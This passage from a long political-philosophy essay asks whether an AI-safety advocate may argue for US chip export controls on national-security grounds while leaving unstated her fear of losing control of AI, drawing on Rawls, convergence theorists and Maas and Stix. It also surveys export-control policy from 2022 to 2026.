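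The advocate does the reverse, giving a political reason and withholding the one that motivates her. The proviso does not forbid this, and the 1987 article may even seem to encourage it. In it, Rawls admits that citizens will sometimes have to assert part of their own doctrine, for instance against someone who thinks salvation is worth a civil war. Even then, he says, they should reveal only as much as they expect will help bring about agreement.

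But a fear of extinction is not a comprehensive doctrine. It consists mostly of a forecast about machines and a wish to stay alive, and protecting life is clearly a political value. Some advocates add a philosophical premise, for example that people who will live thousands of years from now matter as much as people living today, and that premise might count as comprehensive. Rawls also confines public reason to common sense and to the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial," and whether AI could escape human control is controversial. An advocate could give that as her reason for leaving the forecast out, but it is a weak reason for this memo, because a claim about what Chinese forces could do with more chips is also a disputed forecast.

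One of Rawls's historical cases is close to the advocate's. In the 1780s Patrick Henry supported a bill to pay teachers of the Christian religion in Virginia. As Rawls reads him, Henry argued that Christian knowledge restrained vice and kept the peace, not that it was good in itself. James Madison replied mostly in the same terms, pointing out that Christianity had been vigorous under a hostile Roman Empire and that Pennsylvania was prospering without an established church. Henry may also have had religious motives, but Rawls doesn't inquire into them, and Madison didn't need to know them to answer him. Similarly, the legislator can check the advocate's claims about chips without knowing anything about her.

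In his 1997 essay, Rawls gives a separate reason for disclosure. When citizens quarrel over public money for church schools, each side may doubt the other's loyalty to the constitution. Rawls thinks it wise for both sides to explain how their religious or secular convictions support it. In what he calls declaration, people set out their own doctrine, without expecting anyone to share it, to show that they can endorse a reasonable political conception. A Christian may cite the parable of the Good Samaritan and then give political reasons for its conclusion. The advocate could do something similar in one sentence by writing that she worries most about losing control of AI and that the bill also matters for defense.

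Reasoning from conjecture means arguing from premises that one attributes to the listener but does not hold oneself. A secular lawyer might try to show a Muslim neighbor that his faith supports toleration. Rawls requires the lawyer to be sincere and not manipulative, so she has to explain what she is doing and state that she does not assert the premises herself. The memo isn't an example, because the advocate believes what she wrote about military competition. If she thought American military dominance was bad but argued from its desirability anyway, Rawls's standard would require her to tell the legislator that she did not share that premise.

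Near the end of the essay, Rawls writes that citizens need a basis of justification they can share, and that giving justifications "to particular persons and groups here and there until all are covered" does not supply one. An advocate who sends one office a memo about the Chinese army and another a memo about child safety is giving justifications in this piecemeal way. She can correctly answer that Rawls was discussing the basic structure of society and that her bill is ordinary legislation, but for the same reason she cannot call her coalition an overlapping consensus.

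### Different reasons for different people

Some philosophers share Rawls's concern with justifying laws to those who must obey them but think he was wrong to want shared reasons. Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, defends convergence justification, the view that a law can be justified to everyone by different reasons, without any reason that they all share. He and Gerald Gaus had already argued in 2009 that even religious reasons could contribute. Consensus theorists, by contrast, allow only shared or accessible reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*. A reason is accessible, roughly, if other people can assess it by standards they hold in common, whether or not it persuades them.

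Billingham's *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* starts the case for convergence from a principle both camps accept, that a coercive law is justified only if every reasonable citizen has reason to endorse it. The principle doesn't require everyone to have the same reason. A utilitarian might accept a law because it increases welfare, and a Christian because it agrees with the Bible. Each has a reason, so imposing the law respects both. If this is right, citizens don't need to give public reasons for every law they advocate, and may support a law even when their only reasons come from their own doctrine.

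Convergence justification suits the chip coalition better than anything in Rawls does. It allows people to support a law for reasons that differ even at the most basic level. Billingham also applies it to every coercive law, which includes export controls backed by penalties, whereas Rawls confined his requirement to constitutional essentials and basic justice.

Jonathan Quong, a consensus theorist, replies that people can't sincerely support a law on this basis. In Billingham's statement of the argument, Alf and Betty each support a law for a reason drawn from their own doctrine, and each thinks the other's doctrine is false. So Alf must think that Betty has no good reason to accept the law and that it coerces her without justification. If he supports it anyway, he is taking advantage of her mistake.

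Billingham answers that a belief can be justified without being true. Aristotle was justified in believing that the sun went around the earth, given what he could know. Likewise, a woman who rejects the authority of the Torah can see that her Jewish friend has a reason not to eat pork. On his view, justification depends on what follows from a person's own beliefs, after allowing for obvious errors of reasoning and information they could easily get. Quong can accept this as one kind of justification and still hold that a law needs another kind. For him, Alf must think that Betty is actually justified, not just that she reasons well from a false premise.

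Billingham seems right about Aristotle, but the memo does not depend on whether he or Quong is right about laws. The advocate thinks her military claims are true, and if she also thinks they are enough to justify the bill, she can regard the legislator as justified even by Quong's standard. The official has more difficulty regarding her as justified because he finds talk of extinction far-fetched, but he can reply that she also accepts the military argument. Quong's objection would have more force against a coalition whose members thought one another's reasons baseless.

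Taking easily available information into account also constrains lobbyists. If Alf knows that Betty accepts a law only because of a false report, the law is not justified to her, and Billingham agrees that Alf manipulates her if he presents it as justified. An advocate who knew that the controlled chips were useless to an army could not use convergence to excuse the memo.

Billingham considers two more objections and rejects both. The first is that laws justified to different people by different reasons do less to give a society common purposes. That hardly matters to a coalition that will break up after the vote. The second is that convergence involves too little deliberation, which applies fairly well to lobbying. A legislator who hears only the military case isn't prompted to consider the argument about losing control, and that argument might change his mind about what the bill should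 contain.

Convergence theorists also want a law to be justified to every reasonable citizen, including a chip seller who loses his best customer, which is more than any coalition can show. If a dozen groups support a bill for different reasons, it is more likely to pass, but people outside those groups may still have no reason to accept it.

### Tests of sufficiency and stability

The debate over convergence suggests one test for a coalition, which is whether each party has a reason that favors the policy itself and is sufficient by that party's own standards. If a senator votes for chip controls in exchange for a dam in his state, the dam explains his vote but gives him no reason to favor the controls.

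The reason must also still justify supporting the policy after the party has considered the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an antipoverty program that people support out of a shared commitment to justice. If other programs would reduce poverty more, the same people have grounds to withdraw their support. An official who wants a military lead should ask whether chip controls are a better way to get it than an alternative such as buying more computers for the Pentagon. He must also have his facts roughly right, for the reason Billingham gives.

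The advocate in the memo passes this test because she fears catastrophe, though she has not mentioned this reason. The legislator passes only if the military reason, or some other reason of his own, is enough for him. His case needs separate attention because the advocate chose what he would read.

Rawls's contrast between a consensus and a truce supplies a test of stability. An agreement passes if each party would keep the policy even if it became strong enough to write the law alone. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century could pass the test of sufficiency, since avoiding a civil war was reason enough for toleration while neither side could win, but they failed the test of stability because either side would have ended toleration once it had the power to.

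The relevant power is the allies' power over one another, not the balance between the United States and China, which the official cares about. If China stopped being a rival, he might lose interest in chip controls, but he would be responding to a change in the world, not exploiting a weakened partner. The same would be true of the advocate if she stopped fearing a loss of control. An agreement can be stable in Rawls's sense and still end when one party learns something new.

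Members of a coalition may support one clause of a bill for its own sake and another only as part of a bargain. Suppose a bill combines chip controls with compulsory testing of American models, and the official accepts the testing only to win the advocate's support. If he could write the law alone, he would keep the controls and drop the tests. Agreement on the controls would then be firmer than a bargain, while agreement on the tests would be a modus vivendi.

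Ordinary legislation often fails the test of stability without anyone being dishonest. The two states in Rawls's treaty fail it openly, since each knows that the other will comply only while doing so serves its interests. The advocate would be worse off than either state if she took the official's vote for testing as a sign of conviction, because she might trade away an enforcement clause to keep an ally who meant to repeal the tests as soon as he could.

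## Carrying the argument over to AI policy

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Matthijs Maas and Charlotte Stix applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. Two groups of researchers seemed to be getting in each other's way. One worked on harms that were already visible, such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, while the other worried that far more capable systems might come later and could threaten the survival of whole societies. Maas and Stix proposed that the two groups agree on particular policies and set aside their other disagreements. Their paper is the obvious place to look for support for premise 3, which extends the argument from judges and citizens to advocates.

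### The proposal of 2021

Maas and Stix set two conditions for using an incompletely theorized agreement. First, the disagreement has to look intractable, either because nobody expects to settle it soon or because the parties have no time to work through it. Otherwise they would have no reason to put it aside. Second, the parties have to share a practical problem that needs urgent action, since without one they could keep arguing.

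Maas and Stix thought AI policy met both conditions. Researchers differed over how much uncertainty they would accept before acting and over what counted as evidence. They might disagree, for example, about whether the failures of existing systems were small demonstrations of what could go wrong with powerful ones. The field was also young, and Maas and Stix expected its assumptions and interests to become harder to change. They admitted that others could dispute both judgments.

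The argument for cooperation draws on the history of three older technologies. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of the field, and its researchers missed a chance to promote responsible development together. Biologists did better with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. At Asilomar in California in 1975, they met with lawyers and set shared safety standards. In arms control, technical and social scientists united against anti-ballistic-missile systems, which shoot down incoming warheads, after early plans to put nuclear weapons under international control had failed. They agreed closely on what they wanted and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists. Their work helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

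Three chosen cases can't show that unity produces influence, and Maas and Stix offer them only as lessons that may transfer. The cases are also awkward precedents for the memo. Maas and Stix credit Asilomar's effect on policymakers partly to "forthright open and public discussion," and the missile scientists put their ethical aims into the public debate. Maas and Stix don't describe experts in either case winning officials over with a reason that was not their own.

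They suggest four areas where the two groups could agree. The first is the publication of AI research that others could misuse. Some researchers worry about criminals and misinformation, and others worry about the open development of very advanced systems, but both might want authors to take more care. The second is international regulation of military AI, where activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together. The third is policy against AI-made disinformation, since a society that can't tell what is true will handle any problem with AI badly. The fourth is protecting citizens from hidden manipulation. People worried about surveillance today want this, and so do people who fear that one generation could use AI to impose its values on every later one. The list does not include export controls or compute reporting.

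Maas and Stix expect four benefits. The public would be less confused. Policymakers would hear integrated proposals from what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts whose shared knowledge gives their advice weight. Rules could address particular problems without assuming that AI will advance, yet remain useful if it does. And people working in fields such as health care, content moderation and defense, who often face versions of the same problem, could learn from one another.

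Maas and Stix also admit three limits. First, an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle, because parties who haven't examined their differences don't know how far their agreement extends, and a new question may break it. Second, it is a stopgap, and if both groups hurry to agree on one policy, they may cut short the conversation that would have led both to prefer another. Third, they may agree only on a vague principle. "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. Maas and Stix think this is the worst outcome, because it discourages people from arguing about principles without producing a policy.

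All three limits concern how the agreement may disappoint the people who made it, but they don't cover what those people owe the policymakers they address.

### Earlier attempts at a bridge

Others had already tried to reconcile the two groups, mostly by asking them to talk more. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people were wrong to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels were harmful. A researcher called "long-term" might care about very capable systems, lasting effects, uncertain outcomes or extreme ones, each of which is a separate matter of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to say which they meant. Maas and Stix borrow this analysis but offer a way for the two groups to cooperate while their differences remain.

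A closer precedent for the memo is *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015), by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum asked how much practical work against catastrophe depends on caring about people thousands or millions of years from now. He says he accepts concern for those people as a reason to act, but he cites evidence that it moves few people. Johannesson and Johansson (1996) found that people discounted lives saved in a hundred years at 8% a year, which means a life saved in a century counts for about one two-thousandth of a life saved today.

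Baum therefore recommended two methods from other fields. Climate campaigners look for co-benefits, such as money saved or better health from a measure that cuts emissions. Disaster planners build protection into work a town is doing anyway. People who don't care about the far future can support both kinds of measure. He found that these methods cover most actions, but not those that require the greatest sacrifice, such as giving up a dangerous technology. An advocate who has given her allies only reasons based on near-term benefits may lose their support when she asks for such a sacrifice.

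Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) applied the approach to AI. He wanted "presentists" and "futurists" to unite around benefiting society, against researchers who pursue AI only for its intellectual interest. Because policymakers and most AI researchers care more about present problems, he advised that "it will often be advantageous to emphasize near-term AI." He also hoped that some people who joined because of present problems would reflect on the ethics and come to care about future generations.

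That is the memo's tactic, and Baum can't fairly be accused of hiding it, since he recommended it in general terms in a journal anyone can read. But publishing a strategy doesn't inform everyone it is later used on, and the legislator has probably never read *AI & Society*.

### What later authors made of the gap

*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarized the proposal within months and repeated its point that the real disagreements do not fall neatly into two camps. More recent authors have mostly measured how much the camps differ or looked for better ways to bridge their differences.

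Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. More than four in five collaborations stayed within safety research or within ethics research, and 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields. The fields are less divided than these figures suggest, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both, by the study's keyword count.

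They also describe a dispute that would be hard to set aside. Critics of AI safety argue that focusing on remote catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is harming now. Two groups competing for a senator's one free hour can't agree on how to use it without deciding whose problem comes first, whereas two judges can leave the foundations of free speech unresolved because their ruling doesn't depend on them.

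Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways the fields can treat each other. Researchers may try to discredit the other side (radical confrontation), refuse to engage with it (disengagement), share conferences and committees while avoiding hard questions (compartmentalized coexistence), or map their differences and work together where they can (critical bridging). They used a language model to help sort over 3,500 papers into these categories, and 95.4% fell under disengagement. This figure probably overstates hostility, since a paper on debugging an image classifier has little reason to discuss the other field. Coexistence was the most common category among the remaining 163 papers, with 72.

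Their account of coexistence comes close to a critique of the 2021 proposal, though it also fits many looser arrangements. They grant that coexistence lets groups build broad coalitions and "project a unified front to external regulators." But they object that the unity is only apparent, that problems the two fields share may go unnoticed, and that each side can use the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its own priorities. Maas and Stix go further than coexistence by calling for joint research and specific joint policies. Like the coexisting groups, though, they set the disagreement aside, while critical bridging would bring it into the open.

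Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor critical bridging, but only for research problems, and they accept that other approaches may suit other situations. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) uses their four categories and reports that scholars who work across both communities increasingly try to map and close the gap. Because these few papers concern research, they are weak evidence about lobbying, but they suggest that scholars who study the divide have become less content to leave it unexamined.

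Events have changed the case for silence too. Maas and Stix warned that the political mood might turn against AI policy. Kraus (2025) found in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" did not appear in that year's G7 statement on AI and prosperity. An advocate who noticed this had a reason to talk about something else. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. Representative Suhas Subramanyam gave the keynote at a public discussion of those failures, according to LawAI (2026), the legal institute that co-hosted it. The memo's author can no longer assume that a legislator will find the subject outlandish. Her disagreement with a skeptic may also be easier to work through, because they can now argue about incidents as well as forecasts.

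### The people outside the agreement

The scholars in the 2021 paper know that they disagree, because they have attacked each other's priorities in journals and newspapers for years. If they write a joint proposal on disinformation, neither group will think the other has changed its mind.

The legislator who receives the memo is in a different position, because he doesn't know that the advocate's deeper reasons differ from his, so the two have no agreement to leave those reasons alone. It is also odd to call their disagreement intractable when they have never discussed it. She might answer that a two-page memo leaves no time for that discussion, and lack of time does count under Maas and Stix's conditions. But she could still tell him in one sentence that she has another reason.

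Maas and Stix apply Sunstein's theory to the relationship among allies, which is easy to confuse with the coalition's relationship to the officials it wants to influence. In their argument, policymakers are mainly the audience for a "united front," which they think has far more influence than scattered groups. So the memo's defender needs their argument to justify silence toward a policymaker, who by their own account is outside the agreement.

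A united front need not mislead anyone. Its members could tell an official that they disagree about most of AI's dangers but all want this one test. He would then know what they agree on, and might find their agreement more impressive. But if he thinks these experts agree about the dangers when they agree only about the test, he has a false idea of the evidence. Maas and Stix don't recommend leaving officials with that impression, but they don't guard against it either.

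Maas and Stix also give the advocate a reason to hesitate over her choice of argument. They feared that other groups would mobilize faster and spread less beneficial ways of thinking about AI, and they noted a drift toward talk of competition and "arms races." Military competition with China is now a common argument for export controls, and it is the only one in her memo. She can reply that the competition is real, and one memo will not change how Congress sees it. But if most catastrophe-focused advocates argue as she does, they will help entrench the picture of AI that Maas and Stix wanted to prevent, even if every sentence they write is accurate.

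### Three conditions for the transfer

It seems unobjectionable for Sunstein's judges, the sentencing commissioners and the two groups of scholars to stay silent about foundations. Their situations share three features, which can serve as conditions for applying the argument to anyone else.

1. The parties know that their reasons differ.
2. Silence is open to all of them.
3. The speaker's role permits it.

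Knowledge matters because people can't agree to leave a difference alone unless they know it exists. They need not know the details.

The condition that every party may stay silent is about fairness between them. Any judge on a panel may keep her philosophy to herself, or raise it if she thinks the case requires it. If one party can withhold her reasons while another has to disclose his, her silence spares them an argument but also gives her an advantage over him.

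Roles matter because people rely on speakers in different ways. A home buyer expects the surveyor he hired to point out cracks in the foundation, but he doesn't expect that from the seller's lawyer.

A legislator who supports the chip bill meets all three conditions when dealing with other legislators. They know that members vote for the same bill for different reasons, any of them can keep quiet about their reasons, and none has to explain a vote to colleagues. This is the closest political equivalent to Sunstein's court. The legislator's position is weaker with his constituents. They may also keep their reasons for voting to themselves, but he is their representative. If he fears extinction and speaks to them only about China, they can't judge whether he is pursuing ends they would have chosen.

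The defense is harder to make for a think-tank analyst, because readers of her report on chip supply usually don't know what led her to the subject and expect her to have followed the evidence. Her role allows her to leave out extinction when the question is how many processors a factory can make, but not to select evidence for an undisclosed purpose and present the result as a balanced assessment.

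Some writers on AI policy avoid the difficulty by saying where they stand. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for measures that would reduce risk without much effect on innovation, which people unmoved by warnings of catastrophe could accept. It also openly states its premise that AI may bring a change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution within years or decades. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, tells readers they needn't be "completely sold on the fast-takeoff story," the prediction that AI will improve extremely quickly. He says people buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire. This gives skeptics a reason they can use while letting them see that he is less skeptical than they are.

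The lobbyist is the easiest case for the defense. The legislator knows that someone pays her to argue for one side, so he discounts what she says and asks the other side for its view. Her role permits a one-sided argument, and her opponents have the same freedom, since Nvidia's lobbyists don't list all of their company's motives either. The more openly partisan a speaker is, the less she needs to explain her motives. But the legislator has to know whose interests she represents. If he thinks her client is a group of defense hawks when it is actually a group worried about extinction, he will discount for the wrong bias.

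The advocate in the memo falls somewhere between the lobbyist and the analyst. She asks for a vote, as a lobbyist does. But she works for a nonprofit, and she may hope the legislator will trust her more than they would trust Nvidia's representative because she has nothing to sell. She can claim less of the lobbyist's freedom the more she relies on that trust.

The defense is weakest for a civil servant who advises a superior on the chip rules. Her superior has to make the decision and answer for it, so he is entitled to hear the considerations she thinks matter most. If she values the rules mainly because they slow AI down but writes only about the Chinese army, he can't weigh or reject her main reason. Her colleagues may support the same draft for their own reasons, as long as he is told the reasons that bear on the decision.

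American courts have drawn a similar line for the government's public explanations. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The Commerce Department had said it wanted the data to help enforce voting rights. The Court said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency might have had others. But it found that this reason, the only one given, appeared contrived, and it sent the matter back to the department. The memo's author is in a better position than the department was, because she believes her military argument. She also has no statutory power, and a court would never ask her to explain herself.

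### Whether politics expects candor about motives

The defense's best reply is that people in politics have never been expected to disclose all their motives. Legislators hear from interested parties every day and know that each will use the argument most likely to work. A senator who backs a bill to protect the coast may be thinking of the fishing industry, a donor or his own coastal property, and nobody calls the bill a fraud. A duty to disclose would also burden conscientious advocates most, because they would admit their fears about extinction while chip companies went on talking about American jobs. And people who focus on motives often ignore the arguments, as when Nvidia dismissed its opponents as doomers.

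This reply shows that there is no general duty to list one's motives. It also helps with the first condition, because even a legislator who knows nothing about this advocate knows that advocates have reasons they don't mention, so he has some idea that hers may differ from his.

But a reader who is suspicious of advocates in general can allow only for motives he would think of. He thinks of money, ambition and party loyalty because he meets them constantly. Until recently, he would probably not have guessed that someone writing a memo on Chinese military power was mainly afraid of losing control of American AI systems. The custom of leaving some motives unstated also excuses lobbyists and legislators more than analysts, and it hardly excuses a civil servant at all when she advises the person who has to decide.

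Sunstein defended silence partly as a form of respect between people who know they disagree. The reply relies instead on the custom that nobody in politics discloses everything, which is closer to a rule for dealing with rivals who each look after themselves. If that custom is what permits the memo, the advocate can no longer appeal to Sunstein's argument from respect. She is doing what lobbyists do, and the legislator is as entitled to be wary of her as of them.

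## Whether the allies agree on the same policy

Even if the advocate may keep her reasons to herself, this defense of her advocacy still requires that she and the defense official want the same policy (premise 4). Both would say they support export controls, but they could mean different policies. Since 2022, the American government has used that term both for refusing most licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China and for approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of them.

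### Adjustable parts and overlapping sets

To find out what two allies agree on, list the parts of the policy that its drafters could set differently. Most AI rules have these:

- scope, meaning the products, companies or countries the rule covers
- threshold, meaning how large or capable something must be before the rule applies
- exceptions
- duration, such as a fixed expiry date
- who sees any information the rule produces
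- what event would end the rule early

The next step is to determine which setting each ally would choose, given his or her operative reason. The advocate and the official may choose the same scope but disagree about what should end the rule.

Each ally will accept some versions of the policy and reject others. A version is acceptable to an ally if she would rather see it become law than have no law on the subject. Two allies agree only on the versions that both find acceptable. There may be many of these, in which case the allies can leave the details to others, or there may be only one, which neither likes much.

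Suppose a bill would make developers report training runs above a certain number of operations, the calculations a computer performs. The official accepts any threshold from 10²⁶ (a one followed by 26 zeros) to 10²⁷, because he wants to watch only the few leading companies. The advocate accepts anything from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Their ranges overlap only at 10²⁶, so both support the bill with that threshold. Two years later, developers can get the same abilities from a third of the computation, so the advocate worries about smaller runs and her range moves down. Chips have also become cheaper, so more companies train above the threshold. The official never wanted reports from midsize firms, so his range moves up. Neither has changed their reason or misled the other, but no threshold is now acceptable to both.

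Checking the parts of a policy one at a time can miss a conflict. The official might accept a low threshold if the reports stay secret, or public reports if the threshold is high, but not a low threshold with public reports, because that would give Beijing an overview of the American industry. If the advocate insists on both, the two have no version in common, even though the official could accept either demand alone. With three allies, each pair may agree on some version while no version suits all three.

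Maas and Stix warned that incompletely theorized agreements can be brittle, and comparing the sets helps to predict where an agreement will break. In an essay on AI politics, Leicht makes a related point about safety advocates who were encouraged by safety proposals from populist members of Congress. He thinks legislators who float bills face few constraints and might act differently if they had to govern. In his view, "empowering populists based on their current, incidental commitments always carries a risk." A commitment is incidental in this sense if it doesn't follow from what its holder mainly wants.

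### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The first major controls on AI chips concerned what China would do with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says the aim was to limit China's access to chips and its development of AI "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests." It lists military uses and surveillance, but not AI systems that escape human control. In the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said his aim was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

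The Chinese government pursues a strategy it calls military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the defense industry. Sellers often can't tell who will end up using an item, so forbidding sales only to the army would not have been enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore controlled sales to China as a whole and presumed that it would deny most license applications. It made an exception for chipmaking equipment bound for factories in China whose owners were based in the United States or certain friendly countries, and reviewed those applications one by one.

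The advocate had little reason to object, because a rule meant to keep chips from the Chinese army also kept them from Chinese AI developers, and the first revisions mostly tightened it. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the Bureau said its October 2023 rules closed loopholes and restricted chips critical for military advantage.

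In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how many American-designed chips most countries could buy and added controls on the weights of certain advanced models, the learned numbers that make a model work. The firm's summary, *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, describes the rule's aims as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors and giving access to buyers who accept safety and security conditions. Of all the controls, this rule probably came closest to the advocate's reasons, because it made access depend partly on how carefully a buyer would behave. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

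The larger change came in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a Hopper chip, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on January 15. For sales to China, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a score based on how many operations a chip performs per second and how precise they are.

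A seller must also show that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and that the Chinese buyer will screen remote users of the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by citing "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority." Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees the Bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem," according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Officials had also cited American leadership in 2022, but to explain why they were refusing sales.

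The two allies can read the limit of one half differently. If American customers buy a million chips of one kind, Chinese customers may buy up to 500,000, and if American customers buy two million, the Chinese limit rises to a million. An official who wants the United States to stay ahead can accept this, because the ratio holds at any volume. The advocate cares about how fast everyone is moving, and the ratio lets both countries expand as fast as Nvidia can make chips. Many security officials and legislators also opposed the sale, so "the security rationale" doesn't correspond to a single set of policies either. Some of its supporters want China to have as few chips as possible, while others want China to depend on American chips.

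Records released by a House committee show licenses to sell more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China from December 2025 through May 2026, but officials had marked the entries "approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping those products to China, without giving a public reason. Beijing had restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors, and Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong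 for permission to enter the mainland.

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore already needed a license to buy advanced chips, a requirement the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated in May. But the subsidiary could rent time on chips that someone else owned. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau had earlier held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

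A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of this gap. Suppliers now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 points of total processing performance, the output of about 570 chips at the January limit. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for certain American-owned buyers. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips that a foreign data center has already installed if their use changes.

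The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

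At the end of 2026, the United States refuses to sell China its best chips, licenses sales of the second tier, restricts chip rentals and no longer has a special control on model weights. The three bills in the defense package would tighten these rules. The official could accept most of this combination. The advocate would like the restrictions on chips but miss the control on weights, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. She might also prefer renting to selling, because a cloud provider can watch what its customers do and cut them off but has no control over a chip that has reached Shanghai.

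### Where the lead and the slower race come apart

The official and the advocate would also end the controls at different times. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in a Fox News interview allowing Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, when newer chips will have overtaken them. Someone who wants to preserve a lead can accept that schedule, since American companies would have better chips by then. But the same number of Blackwells can train the same model in 2029 as in 2026. The advocate would rather keep the restrictions until developers know how to control such a model, and neither the January nor the November rule mentions that condition.

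They would disagree more sharply over a treaty. Suppose China offers to limit its largest training runs and admit inspectors to its data centers if the United States accepts the same limits and lifts its chip controls. The advocate would be tempted, because she supported the controls to gain time and an inspected limit might gain more. She would still worry about cheating, and some people who share her fears would keep the controls to enforce the treaty. The official has good reason to refuse, because the limits would also bind American developers and the United States would give up its lead in return for a promise.

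Suppose China offers to buy more soybeans and export more minerals in return for chips. Both allies would refuse. They could turn down offers like this for years and look completely united, then split over the first serious offer of a treaty.

So far, the United States has bargained with its controls mainly for the second kind of return. In September 2025, the Bureau extended restrictions on certain foreign companies to businesses that those companies owned at least half of. It suspended this rule from November 10, 2025, until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new limits on its exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

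Negotiations on AI safety have not dealt with chips. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they agreed that a human should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the November agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and would not affect it. The allies could therefore welcome both agreements without choosing between a lead and a treaty.

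The allies would also disagree if the controls succeeded. Suppose American companies get two years ahead. The advocate would want them to use those two years to go slowly, which means letting the lead shrink. But in a January 2025 essay on chip controls, Amodei wrote that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help to make better AI systems. Anyone who hopes for a lasting lead will not want the companies to slow down.

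### Whether the security rationale speeds up the race

Some critics think the advocate's memo works against her purpose. A legislator who sees AI as a contest with China may vote for chip controls, but he may also vote for faster data-center construction, more military AI and fewer rules for American developers. Chinese officials can read the same arguments and conclude that they must catch up whatever the risks. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was seriously racing, since it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder.

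Some scholars of international relations add that governments partly decide what counts as a security threat. Nuclear weapons also offered enormous military advantages, yet they became subject to treaties and a strong norm against their use. On this view, people who call every advance in AI a national security threat help make it one, and they could instead single out the few that are dangerous.

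The controls have angered Beijing. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called them "a bewildering level of unfathomable absurdity," and China restricted its own exports of raw materials for chipmaking, according to *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*. The primer also cites the political scientist Jeff Ding, who argues that if AI does not change society much within ten years, the controls will have split the two countries' supply chains, antagonized China and removed useful levers for international governance, all for little benefit.

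Defenders of the controls can reply that the race began before them. In 2017, five years before the October 2022 rule, the Chinese government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. A shortage of chips also slows even a determined developer. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind.

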